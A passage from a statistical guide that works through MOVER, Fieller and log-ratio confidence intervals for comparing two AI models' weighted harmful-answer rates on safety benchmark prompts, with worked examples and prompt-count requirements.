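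The guide's example has 5 events among 56 people in one group and none among 29 in the other. The interval for the difference is −3.8 to 19.3 percentage points with the Wilson method and −1.0 to 17.7 with the Jeffreys method. The intervals differ partly because ratesci also adjusts the two rates in the Jeffreys version, from 8.9% and 0% to 9.2% and 0.8%.

Clopper–Pearson limits are strictly conservative for a single proportion, but according to ratesci, a MOVER interval for a difference or ratio that uses them is not. The running example uses Wilson limits, as Tang does for proportions.

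### Adding up the variances

A weighted rate is a sum of category rates, each multiplied by its weight, so MOVER can handle it in the same way as a difference. Multiplying a rate by its weight w multiplies its distances to the limits by w too. If the categories have separate prompts, their sampling errors are independent and the squared distances add up. With T for a model's weighted rate, the limits are

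- lower limit: T − √[sum of w² × (p − l)²]
- upper limit: T + √[sum of w² × (u − p)²].

This is the additive-variance method. Tang describes it for the difference between two groups, and leaving out one group's terms gives the version for a single model. Yan and Fernández use the same formula to combine several samples.

It needs the ordinary 95% Wilson interval for every category:

| Category | Weight | Candidate | Reference |
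|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.4 | 2.74% to 8.96% | 6.57% to 14.94% |
| Fraud | 0.3 | 0.78% to 5.03% | 2.04% to 7.69% |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.51% to 4.32% | 0.78% to 5.03% |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.00% to 1.88% | 0.27% to 3.57% |

For the candidate's upper limit, the weighted distances are 0.4 × 3.96 = 1.58 points for violence, 0.91 for fraud, 0.56 for self-harm and 0.19 for privacy. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.92, so the upper limit is 2.9 + 1.92 = 4.82%. The same calculation with the lower distances gives a lower limit of 1.90%. The reference model's interval is 4.18% to 8.06%.

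Violence accounts for about two thirds of the candidate's sum of squares on the upper side, and privacy for about 1%. Squaring the weights makes the large categories dominate, so the evaluators would narrow the interval most by adding violence prompts. Switching to Jeffreys intervals would change the candidate's limits only slightly, to 1.84% and 4.65%.

### Adding up the limits

Multiplying each category's limits by its weight and adding the results, as with the rates, gives too wide an interval. With the 95% limits in the table, the candidate's interval is 1.43% to 6.14%, about 60% wider than the additive-variance interval. This method calculates the lower limit with all four rates at the bottom of their ranges at once, and the upper limit with all four at the top. But the categories are sampled separately, so an unusually high count in one often coincides with a low count in another, and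 the errors partly cancel.

The standard errors show how much the categories' sampling errors cancel. The candidate's weighted standard errors (each category's weight times its standard error from the simple formula) are 0.62 points for violence, 0.30 for fraud, 0.17 for self-harm and 0 for privacy. They add up to 1.09 points, but the standard error of the weighted rate is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is only 0.71 points. Adding up the 95% limits therefore amounts to using about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96, which would give coverage of about 99.7% in a large test.

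Adding up limits does work if the evaluators narrow every category's interval first. Tang calls this the additive confidence interval approach, or the additive-interval method for short. The right amount of narrowing follows from a single equation. If each category's limits are m standard errors from its rate, the weighted sum of the limits is m × (sum of w × s) from the weighted rate. For a 95% interval, that distance should be 1.96 × √(sum of w² × s²). Setting the two equal gives

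m = 1.96 × √(sum of w² × s²) / (sum of w × s).

For the candidate, m is 1.96 × 0.706 / 1.085 = 1.274. For the reference, the standard error of the weighted rate is 0.968 points and the weighted standard errors add up to 1.533 points, so m is 1.238.

The multiplier m depends on how evenly the uncertainty is spread over the categories. It stays at 1.96 if one category contributes all the uncertainty, because nothing cancels, and falls to 1.96 / √K if K categories contribute equally. That is 0.98 for four categories and 0.57 for the 12 in AILuminate. The candidate's privacy category has a standard error of zero, so it doesn't affect m. This becomes a problem when many categories have no harmful answers.

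The next step is to recalculate every Wilson interval with m in place of 1.96. For the candidate on violence, z in the Wilson formula becomes 1.274, and the interval shrinks from 2.74–8.96% to 3.37–7.35%. Taken alone, the narrowed intervals are roughly 80% intervals for the candidate and 78% intervals for the reference. They are only an intermediate step, and evaluators should not report them as the uncertainty of a category. Multiplying the narrowed limits by the weights and adding them up gives the interval for each model:

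| Category | Weight | Candidate, narrowed | Reference, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.4 | 3.37% to 7.35% | 7.67% to 12.94% |
| Fraud | 0.3 | 1.07% to 3.70% | 2.61% to 6.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.73% to 3.05% | 1.09% to 3.64% |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.00% to 0.81% | 0.43% to 2.32% |
| **Weighted sum** | | **1.82% to 4.74%** | **4.11% to 7.96%** |

The candidate's weighted rate is therefore 2.9% (95% interval 1.82% to 4.74%), and the reference's is 5.7% (4.11% to 7.96%).

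The equation for m relies on each limit being exactly m standard errors from the rate. This is true of Wald intervals but only approximately true of Wilson intervals, whose upper limits are further from the rate than their lower limits. Tang proves that the discrepancy becomes negligible in large samples. In small samples, the discrepancy is useful because it preserves the skew that Wald intervals lack.

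### Comparing the two methods

The three ways of calculating an interval for each model give similar widths but different positions:

| Method | Candidate, 2.9% | Reference, 5.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.52% to 4.28% | 3.80% to 7.60% |
| Additive-variance | 1.90% to 4.82% | 4.18% to 8.06% |
| Additive-interval | 1.82% to 4.74% | 4.11% to 7.96% |

Both MOVER intervals lie higher than the Wald interval, and the additive-variance interval lies slightly higher than the additive-interval one. The upper limit matters most to a developer who wants to show that a model's rate stays below some maximum, and the Wald method puts that limit about half a point lower than the MOVER methods do.

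The same pattern appears in Tang's reanalysis of an experiment on whether a substance causes cancer in mice. The mice were grouped by sex and strain into four groups, each with 15 to 18 treated mice and 79 to 90 untreated ones. With Mantel–Haenszel weights, the treated mice had a rate 10.6 percentage points higher. The interval for this difference was 1.3 to 19.8 points with the Wald method, 3.8 to 22.5 with the additive-variance method and 2.9 to 21.6 with the additive-interval method. Tang prefers the additive-interval method because it generally had better coverage in his simulations.

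He also describes a variant that reverses the order of the steps. It first calculates an interval for the difference in each category, then narrows those intervals and adds up their weighted limits. In the mouse data, the result matched that of the additive-interval method to a tenth of a percentage point. For comparing models, the variant has two drawbacks: it gives no separate interval for each model's overall rate, and a ratio generally requires a numerical search instead of a formula.

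### The stratified Wilson interval of 2010

The additive-interval method generalizes a "stratified Wilson" interval that Xin Yan and Xiao Gang Su published in 2010. They also narrowed each stratum's Wilson interval and added up the weighted limits. Tang extended the idea from proportions to any quantity with an estimate, a variance and an interval, and corrected several faults.

One fault is in Yan and Su's interval for the difference between two groups. They put each combined limit into the formula for the variance of a single proportion, as if every stratum had the same rate, instead of using the distances to the combined limits. Tang shows that the resulting interval tends to be too wide when the rates vary greatly. In his simulation with rates of 10% and 60% in two strata, the corresponding test gave a false alarm only about 2% of the time instead of 5%.

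In the running example, Yan and Su's formula instead gives an interval that is too narrow. Its interval for the difference between the models' weighted rates is −5.1 to −0.6 percentage points, about 9% narrower than the additive-interval method's. The formula assumes that every category has the average rate, so it underestimates the variance when the category with the highest rates, violence, also has the largest weight. Safety evaluators may well give the most weight to a category in which models often fail, so they cannot rely on this formula to be conservative.

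Yan and Su also proposed choosing the best weights for each group separately. If the candidate and the reference have different weights, two identical models could appear to differ, as they can after pooling.

### Overlapping intervals

The two models' intervals overlap, since the candidate's ends at 4.74% and the reference's starts at 4.11%, but this overlap doesn't justify concluding that the models might be equally harmful. Both rates can lie in the overlap only if the candidate's is near the top of its interval and the reference's is near the bottom of its own, which seldom happens when the errors are independent. Donner and Zou warn against judging a difference by whether two intervals overlap, and MOVER makes it unnecessary to do so.

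Putting the two overall intervals into the formula for a difference gives

- lower limit: −2.8 − √[(2.90 − 1.82)² + (7.96 − 5.70)²] = −5.3 percentage points
- upper limit: −2.8 + √[(4.74 − 2.90)² + (5.70 − 4.11)²] = −0.4 percentage points.

The interval excludes zero, so the data show that the candidate has the lower weighted rate, although the interval for the difference on violence alone included zero. Per 1,000 prompts in the weighted mix, the candidate would give between 4 and 53 fewer harmful answers than the reference.

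## The Fieller interval for the ratio

The candidate's weighted rate is 2.9% (1.82% to 4.74%), the reference's is 5.7% (4.11% to 7.96%), and the ratio is 0.509. Dividing opposite limits gives a simple interval for the ratio, from 1.82 / 7.96 = 0.23 to 4.74 / 4.11 = 1.15. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that this range contains the true ratio at least 90% of the time if each model's interval has 95% coverage. With separate prompts, its coverage is much higher, about 99% in a large test like the running example, because each end of the range allows for both rates being off by their full margin in opposite directions. Fieller's method avoids this excess width, which here makes the range include 1 even though the interval for the difference has already ruled out equal rates.

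### Testing one ratio at a time

If the true ratio is r, the candidate's true rate minus r times the reference's true rate is zero. An evaluator can therefore test any proposed r by calculating this difference from the data and checking whether it lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The 95% Fieller interval consists of every r that passes.

Let T₁ and T₀ be the weighted rates of the candidate and the reference, and V₁ and V₀ their squared standard errors. If the two models are tested on separate prompts, the standard error of T₁ − r × T₀ is √(V₁ + r²V₀). In the running example, the rates are 2.9 and 5.7 percentage points, V₁ is 0.498 and V₀ is 0.937. For a ratio of 0.8, the difference is −1.66 points and its standard error is 1.05. The difference is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the interval includes 0.8. For a ratio of 1, the difference is −2.8 points, which is 2.3 standard errors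 from zero, so the interval excludes 1.

The statistician E. C. Fieller published the method in 1940, in the appendix to a paper on standardizing insulin. In such work, the ratio is the difference between two preparations' average effects divided by the slope of the line relating effect to dose. Irwin, in *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays*, written no later than 1942, names two predecessors. C. I. Bliss calculated limits of this kind in a numerical example in 1935, and Churchill Eisenhart derived a special case in 1939, but Fieller gave the general result.

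Nobody has to test the ratios one by one. An r passes if (T₁ − rT₀)² is at most 1.96² × (V₁ + r²V₀), and collecting the terms turns this into a quadratic inequality:

a r² − 2b r + c ≤ 0,

where

- a = T₀² − 1.96² × V₀
- b = T₁ × T₀
- c = T₁² − 1.96² × V₁.

The two ratios that only just pass are the roots,

[b ± √(b² − ac)] / a.

In the running example, a is 32.49 − 3.60 = 28.89, b is 16.53 and c is 8.41 − 1.91 = 6.50. The classical Fieller interval therefore runs from 0.252 to 0.892.

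### Three possible outcomes

The ratios that pass lie between the roots only if a is positive, which means that the reference's rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If a is negative, the inequality holds outside the roots, or everywhere if there are no roots:

| Reference's rate, T₀ | T₁²/V₁ + T₀²/V₀ | Ratios that pass |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.96 standard errors from zero | always above 3.84 | A bounded interval |
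| Within 1.96 standard errors of zero | above 3.84 | Everything outside an interval |
| Within 1.96 standard errors of zero | 3.84 or less | Every number |

Von Luxburg and Franz explain the outcomes with a picture. The reference's rate is on the horizontal axis and the candidate's is on the vertical axis, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the observed point. An ellipse around the point shows the sampling error. A ratio is in the confidence set if the line through the origin with that slope touches or crosses the ellipse. If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, these slopes have a highest and a lowest value. Once it reaches the vertical axis, arbitrarily steep lines cross it, and the ratio has no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin crosses it.

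A Fieller set that consists of everything outside an interval can still be informative about harmful outputs. Suppose the candidate gives 20 harmful answers to 200 prompts in one category and the reference gives 3. The set then contains all ratios of at least 2.6 and all ratios of at most −54. A ratio of two rates can't be negative, so we conclude that the candidate gives harmful answers at least 2.6 times as often as the reference. The data are good evidence that the candidate is worse, but they don't put an upper limit on how much worse.

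### Three harmful answers are too few

The classical interval is often unbounded for a single category because harmful answers are rare. If the reference gives x harmful answers to n prompts, its rate squared and divided by its squared standard error is

x / (1 − x/n).

For a rare harm this is roughly x itself. The interval is bounded only if the value exceeds 1.96², or 3.84. With 200 prompts, three harmful answers give 3.05 and four give 4.08, so three or fewer are not enough. (With none at all, the estimated standard error is zero and the classical method breaks down completely.)

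Testing the reference model on more prompts helps only if it gives more harmful answers. With three harmful answers, the interval for the ratio is unbounded whether the model was given 200 prompts or 200,000, even though the larger test determines its rate to within a few thousandths of a percent. This happens because the classical method in effect uses the Wald interval for the reference's rate. That interval still extends below zero for three harmful answers in 200,000, and the ratio is unbounded whenever the interval for its denominator includes zero.

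A fourth harmful answer does not solve the problem. On self-harm prompts, where the candidate gave 3 harmful answers and the reference gave 4, the classical interval runs from −0.10 to 25.6. It is bounded, but the lower limit is impossible for a ratio of rates, and the upper limit is so large mostly because *a* is close to zero.

### MOVER limits in place of symmetric variances

The remedy is to test each candidate ratio r with a MOVER interval for the difference. Donner and Zou published the resulting formula in 2012, and Newcombe extended it in 2016 under the name MOVER-R. Tang applies it to weighted rates.

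Let L and U be the limits of a model's interval. For a given r, the MOVER interval for T₁ − rT₀ is

- lower limit: T₁ − rT₀ − √[(T₁ − L₁)² + r²(U₀ − T₀)²]
- upper limit: T₁ − rT₀ + √[(U₁ − T₁)² + r²(T₀ − L₀)²].

At the smallest r that passes, the lower limit of this difference is exactly zero. At the largest r, the upper limit is zero. Squaring leads to the same quadratic as before, but with different values of a and c at each end:

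| | a | c | Limit for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | T₀² − (U₀ − T₀)² | T₁² − (T₁ − L₁)² | [b − √(b² − ac)] / a |
| Upper end | T₀² − (T₀ − L₀)² | T₁² − (U₁ − T₁)² | [b + √(b² − ac)] / a |

As before, b is T₁ × T₀. The lower end of the interval uses the candidate's lower limit and the reference's upper limit, as it does for a difference.

The formula for the lower limit still works if a is negative, but it divides by zero if a is zero, which happens when U₀ is twice T₀. Software can avoid this by using the equivalent form c / [b + √(b² − ac)], as long as the candidate has at least one harmful answer. If the candidate has none, the lower limit is 0.

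These formulas use the limits from the additive-interval method directly. For the additive-variance method, each squared distance becomes the sum of the categories' squared, weighted distances. In R, the function MOVERR (Schaarschmidt, *MOVER-R method by Donner and Zhou (2012)*) takes only the two estimates and their limits. It is meant for uncorrelated estimates, so it does not suit two models that answered the same prompts.

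The four categories of the running example show how much the choice of limits matters when counts are small:

| Category | Harmful answers, candidate and reference | Ratio | Classical Fieller | Fieller with Wilson limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 10 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 1.02 | 0.24 to 1.03 |
| Fraud | 4 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 to 1.84 | 0.16 to 1.58 |
| Self-harm | 3 and 4 | 0.75 | −0.10 to 25.6 | 0.18 to 3.11 |
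| Privacy | 0 and 2 | 0.00 | every number | 0 to 2.74 |

The methods give nearly the same interval for violence. For privacy, the classical interval includes every ratio, while the MOVER interval rules out that the candidate's harmful-output rate is three times the other model's. Every interval includes 1, so no single category shows that the candidate is safer.

In the example with 20 and 3 harmful answers, MOVER gives 2.1 to 20.7 instead of "at least 2.6". The upper limit is finite because the Wilson interval for the reference model's rate, 0.5% to 4.3%, excludes zero.

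### Why the interval is always one piece

An interval in two pieces would be awkward to report, and statisticians have often held this against Fieller's method. Tang proves that it cannot happen if both rates are zero or positive. His argument follows the test statistic

Z(r) = (T₁ − rT₀) / √(V₁ + r²V₀)

as r rises from zero. Its slope is

−(T₀V₁ + rT₁V₀) / (V₁ + r²V₀)^(3/2),

which is negative for every r from zero upward, provided that both variances are positive and at least one of the rates is. The statistic therefore falls steadily, from T₁/√V₁ at r = 0 toward −T₀/√V₀ as r grows without limit. It can pass +1.96 only once and −1.96 only once, and the ratios that survive the test are the unbroken stretch between those two points. The second piece of a classical Fieller set consists entirely of negative ratios.

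By the same argument, the upper limit is infinite if T₀/√V₀ is 1.96 or less, because the statistic then never reaches −1.96. MOVER recovers √V₀ for the upper end as (T₀ − L₀)/1.96, so T₀/√V₀ equals 1.96 × T₀/(T₀ − L₀), which is greater than 1.96 whenever L₀ is above zero. The upper limit is therefore infinite only if the reference's lower limit, L₀, is zero. With Wilson intervals, that happens only if the reference gave no harmful answers in any category with a positive weight, so a single harmful answer in such a category makes the upper limit finite, though it may be very high.

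### The interval for the running example

With the limits from the additive-interval method, the lower end has a = 5.7² − 2.263² = 27.370 and c = 2.9² − 1.083² = 7.238. The upper end has a = 5.7² − 1.589² = 29.965 and c = 2.9² − 1.841² = 5.021. The limits are

- lower: [16.53 − √(273.24 − 27.370 × 7.238)] / 27.370 = 0.287
- upper: [16.53 + √(273.24 − 29.965 × 5.021)] / 29.965 = 0.921.

The candidate gives harmful answers 0.51 times as often as the reference, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.92. The other versions give similar results:

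| Method | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Fieller, additive-interval limits | 0.287 to 0.921 |
| Fieller, additive-variance limits | 0.296 to 0.926 |
| Classical Fieller | 0.252 to 0.892 |

The classical interval is lower at both ends because it uses a margin of 1.38 points on each side of the candidate's observed rate, while the additive-interval limits are 1.08 points below that rate and 1.84 points above it. The smaller margin below raises the ratio's lower limit, and the larger margin above raises its upper limit. The reference's limits are also asymmetric, which lowers both of the ratio's limits, but the candidate's asymmetry has a larger effect because the candidate has half as many harmful answers.

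The additive-variance limits for the candidate are slightly higher again, and so are the resulting limits for the ratio. In Tang's reanalysis of the mouse experiment, where the treated animals developed cancer 2.67 times as often, the two methods differ mainly at the lower end. The additive-variance method gives an interval of 1.44 to 5.03, and the additive-interval method gives 1.37 to 5.09.

All three intervals for the running example exclude 1. This agrees with the MOVER interval for the difference, as it must, because testing r = 1 is the same as testing whether the difference is zero. Swapping the models doesn't change the conclusion. The reference gives harmful answers 1.97 times as often as the candidate, with an interval from 1/0.921 = 1.09 to 1/0.287 = 3.48.

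The interval is much less helpful for grading. It extends well to either side of 0.5, AILuminate's cut-off between Good and Very Good, so 800 prompts per model are too few to tell which of the two grades the candidate deserves. They are enough to rule out Fair, which starts at 1.5.

### Are unbounded intervals useless?

The Taylor or delta method, which Franz (2007) describes in *Ratios*, always gives two finite limits, whereas the Fieller interval can contain every possible ratio. The delta method treats the ratio as roughly linear in the two rates and puts symmetric limits around the estimate. For self-harm in the running example, it gives −0.4 to 1.9, while the classical Fieller interval reaches 25.6.

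Irwin had already answered the objection in 1942. In his field the denominator was the slope of the dose-response line, and he thought infinite limits were "only common sense" if the data did not clearly show a slope, because potency can't be estimated from an assay in which the dose makes no difference. The customary approximation still gave finite limits in such cases, and he warned that these could be extremely misleading. Even when both methods gave finite limits, the limits could differ greatly. For one laboratory's estimate of the dose of vitamin E needed for fertility in rats, where the slope was 2.7 times its standard error, the approximate 95% limits were 58% and 172% of the estimate, while the exact limits were 19% and 143%.

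Irwin cites a British standard that required the exact formula unless the slope was more than 7.75 times its standard error. He adds that anyone who has checked this condition might as well use the exact formula. For a single category of rare harmful outputs, the rule would allow an approximate formula only if the reference model had given more than about 60 harmful answers.

Gleser and Hwang, in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets* (1987), studied a broad class of problems in which the data may fail to pin down a parameter, including regressions whose explanatory variable is measured with error. They proved that no interval for such a parameter can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage above zero. Koschat, in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* (1987), proved that no method for the ratio of two normal means can always give bounded intervals and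 keep its stated coverage. He also showed that, within a large class of sensible methods, only Fieller's has exactly the stated coverage.

A larger test does not solve the problem. In *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* (1992), Hwang and Liu restate the result for the regression problems: for any sample size fixed in advance, intervals with finite length have a minimum coverage of zero.

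The same conclusion holds for counts. If two models each answer 200 prompts in one category, there are 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible results. If a method gives a finite upper limit for every result, one of those limits is the highest, say 5,000. If the candidate's true rate is 5% and the reference's is one in a million, the true ratio is 50,000, which is above every limit the method can give, so the interval always misses it. Raising the limits does not help, because the reference's true rate could be even lower.

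This argument doesn't apply to the MOVER interval, because its upper limit is infinite when the reference has no harmful answers. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 0.05%, a ratio of 100. With 200 prompts per model, the reference gives no harmful answers in about 90% of tests, and the interval then has no upper limit and includes 100. In nearly all the remaining tests, the upper limit is finite and too low. For instance, it is about 60 when the candidate gives 10 harmful answers and the reference gives one. Overall coverage is about 91%, almost all of it from unbounded intervals, so infinite limits are necessary for good coverage but don't guarantee 95%.

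The theorems matter only if the denominator might be close to zero. Evaluators who know that a reference model fails on at least 5% of their prompts can safely use a method that always gives finite limits. Franz's simulations also show that the Taylor method is a very good approximation when the denominator's standard error is small compared with its value.

### Reporting only the bounded intervals

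Some researchers report no ratio when its interval would be unbounded. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misaligned behavior in language models, reports a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero, and otherwise declares the reference unusable. This rule prevents readers from mistaking a ratio inflated by a tiny denominator for a large effect.

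But under this rule, the 95% coverage includes intervals that contain every number, and these always contain the true ratio. If 10% of tests gave such intervals, the others would need to contain the true ratio only 94.4% of the time for overall coverage to reach 95%. Coverage among the others can be far lower when the denominator is close to zero. In *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, Tsao (1998) proved that the minimum coverage of Fieller's method can be zero when only finite intervals are counted.

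Publishing a ratio only if its classical interval is bounded also distorts the estimates. Suppose a category has 200 prompts and the true rates are 5% for the candidate and 0.5% for the reference. The interval is bounded only if the reference gives at least four harmful answers, which happens in about 2% of tests. Its observed rate in those tests is at least 2%, four times its true rate, so the published ratios would average 2.5 or less, although the true ratio is 10.

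Franz mentions Tsao and Hwang's proposal to report 100% confidence for an unbounded interval and 95% for any other. Safety evaluators can more simply publish the interval, bounded or not, together with both rates. A finding such as "at least 2.6 times as often" is still useful, and the confidence interval for the difference between the rates always has finite limits.

### Penalized MOVER-R

MOVER-R needs more care if the denominator's interval spans zero. *On ratio measures of population heterogeneity for meta-analyses* (2020) did not use the method because the average effect in its denominators could be positive or negative. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *MOVER-R and Penalized MOVER-R Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Two Quantities*, derived the method again without assuming that the denominator's interval excludes zero. They found that it can then produce unbounded intervals,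 as Fieller's method can, and proposed a penalized version that is always bounded.

A penalty of this kind pushes the estimated denominator away from zero. In the closely related penalized Fieller method, which *Gene-Based Methods for Estimating the Degree of the Skewness* applies to genetic data, a positive denominator T₀ becomes

T₀/2 + √(T₀²/4 + 0.96 × V₀),

where 0.96 is 1.96²/4, a value that always keeps the interval bounded. The method then adjusts the numerator to reduce the resulting bias. In the running example, the formula would raise the reference's weighted rate only from 5.70% to 5.85%, but its privacy rate from 1.0% to 1.35%. The penalty has little effect on a well-measured denominator and a large one on a denominator near zero.

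Wang and colleagues prove that their version differs from ordinary MOVER-R only by a term that quickly becomes negligible as samples grow. In the settings they simulated, it generally had better coverage and a smaller median width. These results are consistent with the 1987 theorems, which concern the worst case. An interval that is always bounded must still miss the true ratio when the reference model's true rate is close enough to zero.

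Harmful-output rates seldom need the penalty. A Wilson interval never extends below zero, and it reaches zero only if the model in the denominator gave no harmful answers. In that case, a finite upper limit for the ratio would come from the penalty, not the data. The penalized version is more relevant to denominators that can be negative, such as the reduction in harmful answers from a safeguard.

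## The log-ratio interval and the number of prompts it requires

Evaluators can avoid Fieller's quadratic by calculating an interval for the logarithm of the ratio and converting its limits back. In the running example, this gives almost the same interval. Before running a test, evaluators can also use the calculation in reverse to find how many prompts it needs.

### Why logarithms suit ratios

If one model gives harmful answers twice as often as another, the ratio of their rates is 2 or 0.5, depending on which model is in the numerator. Equal rates give a ratio of 1, and 2 is farther from 1 than 0.5 is. On the natural log scale, the two ratios become 0.69 and −0.69, which are equally far from 0, the value for equal rates.

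Observed ratios are lopsided in the same way. Suppose two models are equally harmful, the harm is rare, and each model gives 20 harmful answers on average. About 95% of the observed ratios would lie between roughly 0.54 and 1.86, a range that extends almost twice as far above 1 as below it. Their logarithms would lie between −0.62 and 0.62. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate therefore suits the logarithm better than the ratio. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives this as the reason medical statisticians always analyze such ratios on the log scale.

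### The delta method

The delta method treats ln T, the logarithm of the weighted rate T, as a straight line over short distances. Its slope is 1/T, so a small error e in T changes ln T by about e/T. The method therefore estimates the standard error of ln T by dividing the standard error of T by T. This gives 0.706 / 2.9 = 0.243 for the candidate and 0.968 / 5.7 = 0.170 for the reference.

The logarithm of the ratio is ln T₁ − ln T₀. With separate prompts the two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

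variance of ln(T₁/T₀) = V₁/T₁² + V₀/T₀².

Tang proves this for weighted rates. *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* gives the general formula for rates of injury deaths. That formula also subtracts a covariance term, which is zero when the models answer separate prompts.

In the running example, the variance is 0.059 + 0.029 = 0.088 and the standard error is 0.297. The logarithm of 0.509 is −0.676, so its interval is −0.676 ± 1.96 × 0.297, or −1.258 to −0.094. Exponentiating both limits gives 0.284 to 0.910 for the ratio. This is the same as dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.79, so neither limit can be negative.

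### The Katz interval for one category

In a single category, V is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing it by p² leaves (1 − p)/(np), which equals 1/x − 1/n for x harmful answers to n prompts. The variance of the log ratio becomes

1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀.

Katz and colleagues published the resulting interval in 1978. When harm is rare, the terms with n hardly matter and the variance is close to 1/x₁ + 1/x₀. For the violence category, with counts of 10 and 20, the full formula gives a variance of 0.14 and the short one gives 0.15.

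Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that the Katz interval's coverage is usually above 95%, while an earlier study by Price and Bonett had found coverage far below that. The results probably differ because of how the studies treated samples with a zero count, for which the formula is undefined. Fagerland and colleagues counted these as intervals from zero to infinity, which always contain the true ratio. When they left such samples out, their results agreed with the earlier ones.

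Taking the logarithm of the ratio does not remove all the skew. In *Confidence Limits to the Risk Ratio*, Bailey (1987) proposed raising the ratio to a power chosen to minimize the skew, and considered the resulting interval more stable than the Katz interval. Using Wilson limits is another way to improve the interval, and it also works for weighted rates.

### The log-ratio interval with MOVER limits

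The MOVER version replaces the standard errors with the logarithms of each limit divided by its estimate. With L and U for the limits of each model's weighted rate, the interval for the log ratio is

- lower limit: ln(T₁/T₀) − √[ln²(L₁/T₁) + ln²(U₀/T₀)]
- upper limit: ln(T₁/T₀) + √[ln²(U₁/T₁) + ln²(L₀/T₀)].

With the additive-interval limits, the lower end of the log-ratio interval uses ln(1.817/2.9) = −0.468 and ln(7.963/5.7) = 0.334, and the square root of their summed squares is 0.575. The upper end uses ln(4.741/2.9) = 0.492 and ln(4.111/5.7) = −0.327, and the same calculation gives 0.590. The interval is therefore −1.251 to −0.086 for the log ratio and 0.286 to 0.918 for the ratio.

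This is close to the 0.284 to 0.910 from the delta method because Wilson limits are nearly symmetric on the log scale. Multiplying the two Wilson limits for a rate p gives p² × n/(n + 1.96²), which is almost p² unless the test is very small. The ratio of the upper limit to the observed rate is therefore about the same as the ratio of the observed rate to the lower limit. For the candidate's weighted rate, these ratios are 1.63 and 1.60.

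The choice of limits matters more when counts are very small. Fagerland and colleagues use a trial in which 7 of 34 children with cardiac arrest survived for 24 hours on a standard dose of epinephrine, compared with 1 of 34 on a high dose. The ratio is 7, and the Katz interval runs from 0.91 to 54. Koopman's interval, one of the two that performed best in their comparison, runs from 1.21 to 43, and putting Wilson limits into the log-ratio formula gives 1.20 to 43. The Katz formula in effect sets limits a factor of 7 above and below the rate of 1 in 34, while the Wilson limits differ from that rate by a factor of only five to six.

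For the additive-variance method, Tang divides the distance from the estimate to each limit by the estimate, instead of taking the logarithm of the limit over the estimate. This can change the conclusion. In the running example, the candidate's upper limit gives 1.92 / 2.9 = 0.66, while the logarithm would be 0.51. The resulting interval is 0.30 to 1.04, which includes 1, while taking logarithms of the additive-variance limits gives 0.295 to 0.922, which does not. Tang's interval is also wider in the mouse experiment, where its upper limit is 5.69, compared with 5.08 for the log-ratio interval with additive-interval limits.

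### Agreement with the Fieller interval

The Fieller interval for the running example, 0.287 to 0.921, is almost identical to the log-ratio interval because both methods combine the relative errors of the two rates by adding squares. If evaluators knew the reference's rate exactly, both formulas would give L₁/T₀ and U₁/T₀. The methods differ only in how they combine two uncertain rates, and that difference is small even for the low counts in the single categories:

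| Category | Harmful answers, candidate and reference | Katz | Log-ratio with Wilson limits | Fieller with Wilson limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 10 and 20 | 0.24 to 1.04 | 0.24 to 1.03 | 0.24 to 1.03 |
| Fraud | 4 and 8 | 0.15 to 1.63 | 0.16 to 1.57 | 0.16 to 1.58 |
| Self-harm | 3 and 4 | 0.17 to 3.31 | 0.18 to 3.09 | 0.18 to 3.11 |
| Privacy | 0 and 2 | none | none | 0 to 2.74 |

Without Wilson limits, the log-ratio and Fieller methods give different intervals when the reference model produces only a few harmful answers. On self-harm prompts, the Katz interval has an upper limit of 3.31, while the classical Fieller interval has an upper limit of 25.6. With Wilson limits, the main difference is that the log-ratio interval does not exist if either weighted rate is zero, which is why Tang prefers the Fieller interval for ratios.

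### Count harmful answers, not prompts

The Katz variance also shows how large a test has to be. If two models are about equally harmful and each gives x harmful answers, the variance of the log ratio is about 2/x. To estimate the ratio to within a factor f in either direction, 1.96 × √(2/x) must equal ln f, so

x = 2 × (1.96 / ln f)².

For a factor of 1.5 this gives 2 × (1.96 / 0.405)², or about 47 harmful answers from each model. An observed ratio of 1 would then have an interval from 0.67 to 1.5. The number of prompts matters only because it determines how many harmful answers to expect:

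| Factor in either direction | Harmful answers from each model | Prompts per model at a 1% rate | Prompts per model at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 1.25 | 154 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| 1.1 | 846 | 84,600 | 846,000 |

Measuring the ratio between two equally safe models therefore takes ten times as many prompts if both models' harmful-output rates are ten times lower. When the ratio is far from 1, the model with fewer harmful answers contributes most of the uncertainty. If the candidate is half as harmful as the reference, estimating the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 requires about 35 harmful answers from the candidate and 70 from the reference, or 7,000 prompts each if the reference's rate is 1%. Extra prompts for the reference alone help only up to a point, because the candidate needs at least 24 harmful answers even if the evaluators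 know the reference's rate exactly.

Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, but his calculation is for detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. At a harmful-output rate of 1%, 1,000 prompts produce about 10 harmful answers per model, which is enough to estimate a ratio near 1 only to within a factor of 2.4.

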